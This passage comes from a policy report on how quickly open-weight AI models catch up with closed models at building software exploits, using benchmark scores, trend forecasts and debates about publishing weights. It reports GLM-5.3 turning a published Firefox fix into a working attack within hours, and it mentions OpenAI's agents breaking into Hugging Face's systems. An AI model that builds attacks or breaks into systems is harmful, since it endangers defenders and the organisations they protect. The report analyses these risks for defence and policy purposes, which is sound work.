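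Depending on the threshold, open models caught up in three, four or seven months, or still hadn't when AISI last published a result. The seven-month figure depends on a gap of less than three points between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4% on ExploitBench in August. Two sets of testers got scores for GLM-5.2 that differed by three points, so GLM-5.3 may already have caught up.

The CyberGym result is the least informative. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports 83.1% for Mythos Preview, and Baptista and Chen of Reuters report 83.8% for its successor, Mythos 5. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.6%. These models differ in age but score almost the same, so they have probably reached the limit of what the test can measure. An open model that ties with them may still be less capable. Epoch AI gives the same explanation for early confusion about how far Mythos Preview was ahead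 of GPT-5.5.

K3.1 Pro's ExploitBench score also needs checking, because it comes from Moonshot AI and nobody had independently verified the company's hacking results when it announced the model. K3.1 Pro's scores on familiar programming tests show signs of being inflated, and its hacking scores might be too.

The choice of threshold matters even more for GPT-6 Astra. These are Moonshot AI's own figures, as IT之家 reproduces them:

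| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, command-line tasks | 65.7% | 58.2% |
| GPQA Diamond | 94.2% | 96.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 51.1% | 53.6% |
| ExploitBench | 74.7% | 100% |
| ExploitGym, another test of building exploits | 20.7% | 42.4% |

Two months after Astra came out, an open model beat it on command-line tasks and came within three points of it on the two knowledge tests, but was far behind on exploits. Someone who chose GPQA Diamond as the threshold would have expected an open model to match Astra within weeks and badly underestimated how long defenders had.

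The trend in exploit scores gives a rough check on the dates for Astra. On ExploitBench, the odds for the best open model (its score divided by its shortfall from 100%) rose from 1.2 with GLM-5.3 to 3.0 with K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out 68 days later. If the odds kept multiplying by 2.5 every 68 days, an open model would score 90% in late January 2027, 95% in late March and 99% in late July. It would never reach Astra's 100%, because a perfect score has infinite odds. On ExploitGym, where Astra is well below the maximum, the same method suggests an open model would match its score in early May.

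These dates span the same months as the simple forecast, but a trend through two models from different companies is weak support for it. Moonshot AI had also held its model back by filtering, and the trend would probably have been steeper otherwise.

### Why past lags may mislead

An average lag is a poor guide when closed models advance in jumps. AISI measured its lag of four to seven months against closed models released by February 2026, and it warns that the figure doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. On Epoch AI's cyber index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend. Open models that stayed four months behind that trend would have needed about eleven months, until March 2027, to match Mythos Preview.

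GLM-5.3 caught up much faster than that at building exploits, because Z.ai trained it specifically for hacking. Open models can therefore improve suddenly too, but that depends on a developer deciding to work on a skill, and an average of past lags can't predict that decision.

Restricted models make it unclear when to start measuring open models' lag. Anthropic had Mythos Preview before it announced the model in April, so open models lagged further behind the company's private frontier than the public dates suggest. But GLM-5.3 may have been the first model with comparable skill at exploits that people outside Project Glasswing could use.

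Restricting access to a model can also lengthen future lags. Developers of open models can't train on the answers of a model they can't use, and they learn less about what it can do. AISI and CAISI can test restricted models, but most other researchers have to rely on the developer's figures.

The forecast also depends on someone publishing weights. Meta published Llama's weights but kept its later Muse Spark closed. Most of the leading open models come from China, which in October 2026 proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and limiting exports of AI tools that find software flaws. If officials applied such rules to published weights, Chinese developers might have to withhold their best hacking models.

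Moonshot AI aims not to publish a model that would be better at hacking than every existing one, according to The Indian Express. It could still publish one as good as GPT-6 Astra once OpenAI had released something better, so this limit hardly affects a forecast of when open models will catch up.

If one developer stops publishing open models, the effect is limited while others continue, because the lag depends on the most capable developer still willing to publish. If that developer stopped and the next was three months behind it, the lag would grow by about three months. It would grow without limit only if every developer near the frontier stopped.

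### Using the time before open models catch up

AISI describes the lag as time to prepare. Defenders with access to the best closed models can look for flaws in their own systems before attackers get similar models without safeguards. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls this interval an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025).

Toner argues that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls over time, so more and more people can reach it. Stopping them all would require increasingly intrusive control over computers and software. She therefore recommends assuming that a capability will eventually spread and using the time before it does to make society more resilient. She thinks limits on access can still be useful if they lengthen that time.

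A buffer helps only if defenders know about the danger, have the tools and can act in time. Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, were attempts to provide the tools. The buffer for exploits lasted between four and seven months after Mythos Preview. A software company can fix many flaws in that time, but a hospital that depends on old equipment may not be able to install the fixes.

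Defenders can also have a much shorter deadline, as they do with Firefox. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, but GLM-5.3 needed only 12 to 48 hours to turn a published fix into an attack. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, which would deny attackers advance notice without restricting the model.

According to the forecast for Astra, defenders have until some time between January and July 2027 to prepare. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has already told organisations to revisit their risk assessments because of the Zero Energy results. It also cautioned that those results don't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

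### The benefits of publishing weights

Open models have advantages that closed ones can't easily match. An organisation can run one without sending confidential data to the developer, adapt it to its own work, and rely on it not to change or disappear. AISI lists these benefits alongside the risks, and adds that some safety research, including some of its own, requires access to the weights.

Defenders use open models too. Hugging Face, which hosts most published weights, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Moonshot AI makes a similar argument about old software, which gets little attention from security experts. An organisation that can't join a programme like Glasswing could use an open model to inspect such software.

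Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks Delangue's argument is overstated. He says a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. Both may be right about different defenders, since Hugging Face has skilled engineers who can put a new model to work during an attack, and many hospitals don't. Ament and colleagues make no claim about which side open models help more overall, and their experiments tested only the attacker's side.

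### Marginal risk and absolute danger

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that the danger of an open model should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what people could already do with closed models or older tools such as web search. An analyst starts with a specific threat, estimates the existing risk and the strength of existing defences, and then looks for evidence that open models add to that risk. The analyst should also consider how easily defenders could respond and state the assumptions behind the analysis. Kapoor and colleagues found that most earlier studies of misuse left out some of these steps.

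The Firefox experiment is incomplete by this standard. It shows that GLM-5.3 can build the attack cheaply, but a skilled person could already have built it from the same published fix. The experiment had no comparison group, so it didn't measure how many more people could build the attack with the model. The laboratory trial with biology novices came closer to measuring marginal risk, because half the participants had only the internet.

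The result also depends on the baseline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each new open model raises the yearly risk of a serious attack by 10% relative to the previous one. After ten releases, the risk is 2.6 times as high as at the start. Developers who compare each model only with the previous one could still approve all ten. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available before the first release, would show the total increase.

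Papadatos argues for watching whether a model can do a particular harmful thing, not how far it trails closed models. "The frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk," he says, and developers shouldn't publish dangerous capabilities. The White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models for cyber risk reportedly left out open models, which makes little sense if he is right.

The lag still matters where defenders keep up with the frontier. A company that checks its software with the latest closed model may find and fix the flaws that an attacker's older open model could exploit, and a longer lag gives it more time to do so. For a hospital that can't update its equipment, the lag matters only until an open model is good enough to break in.
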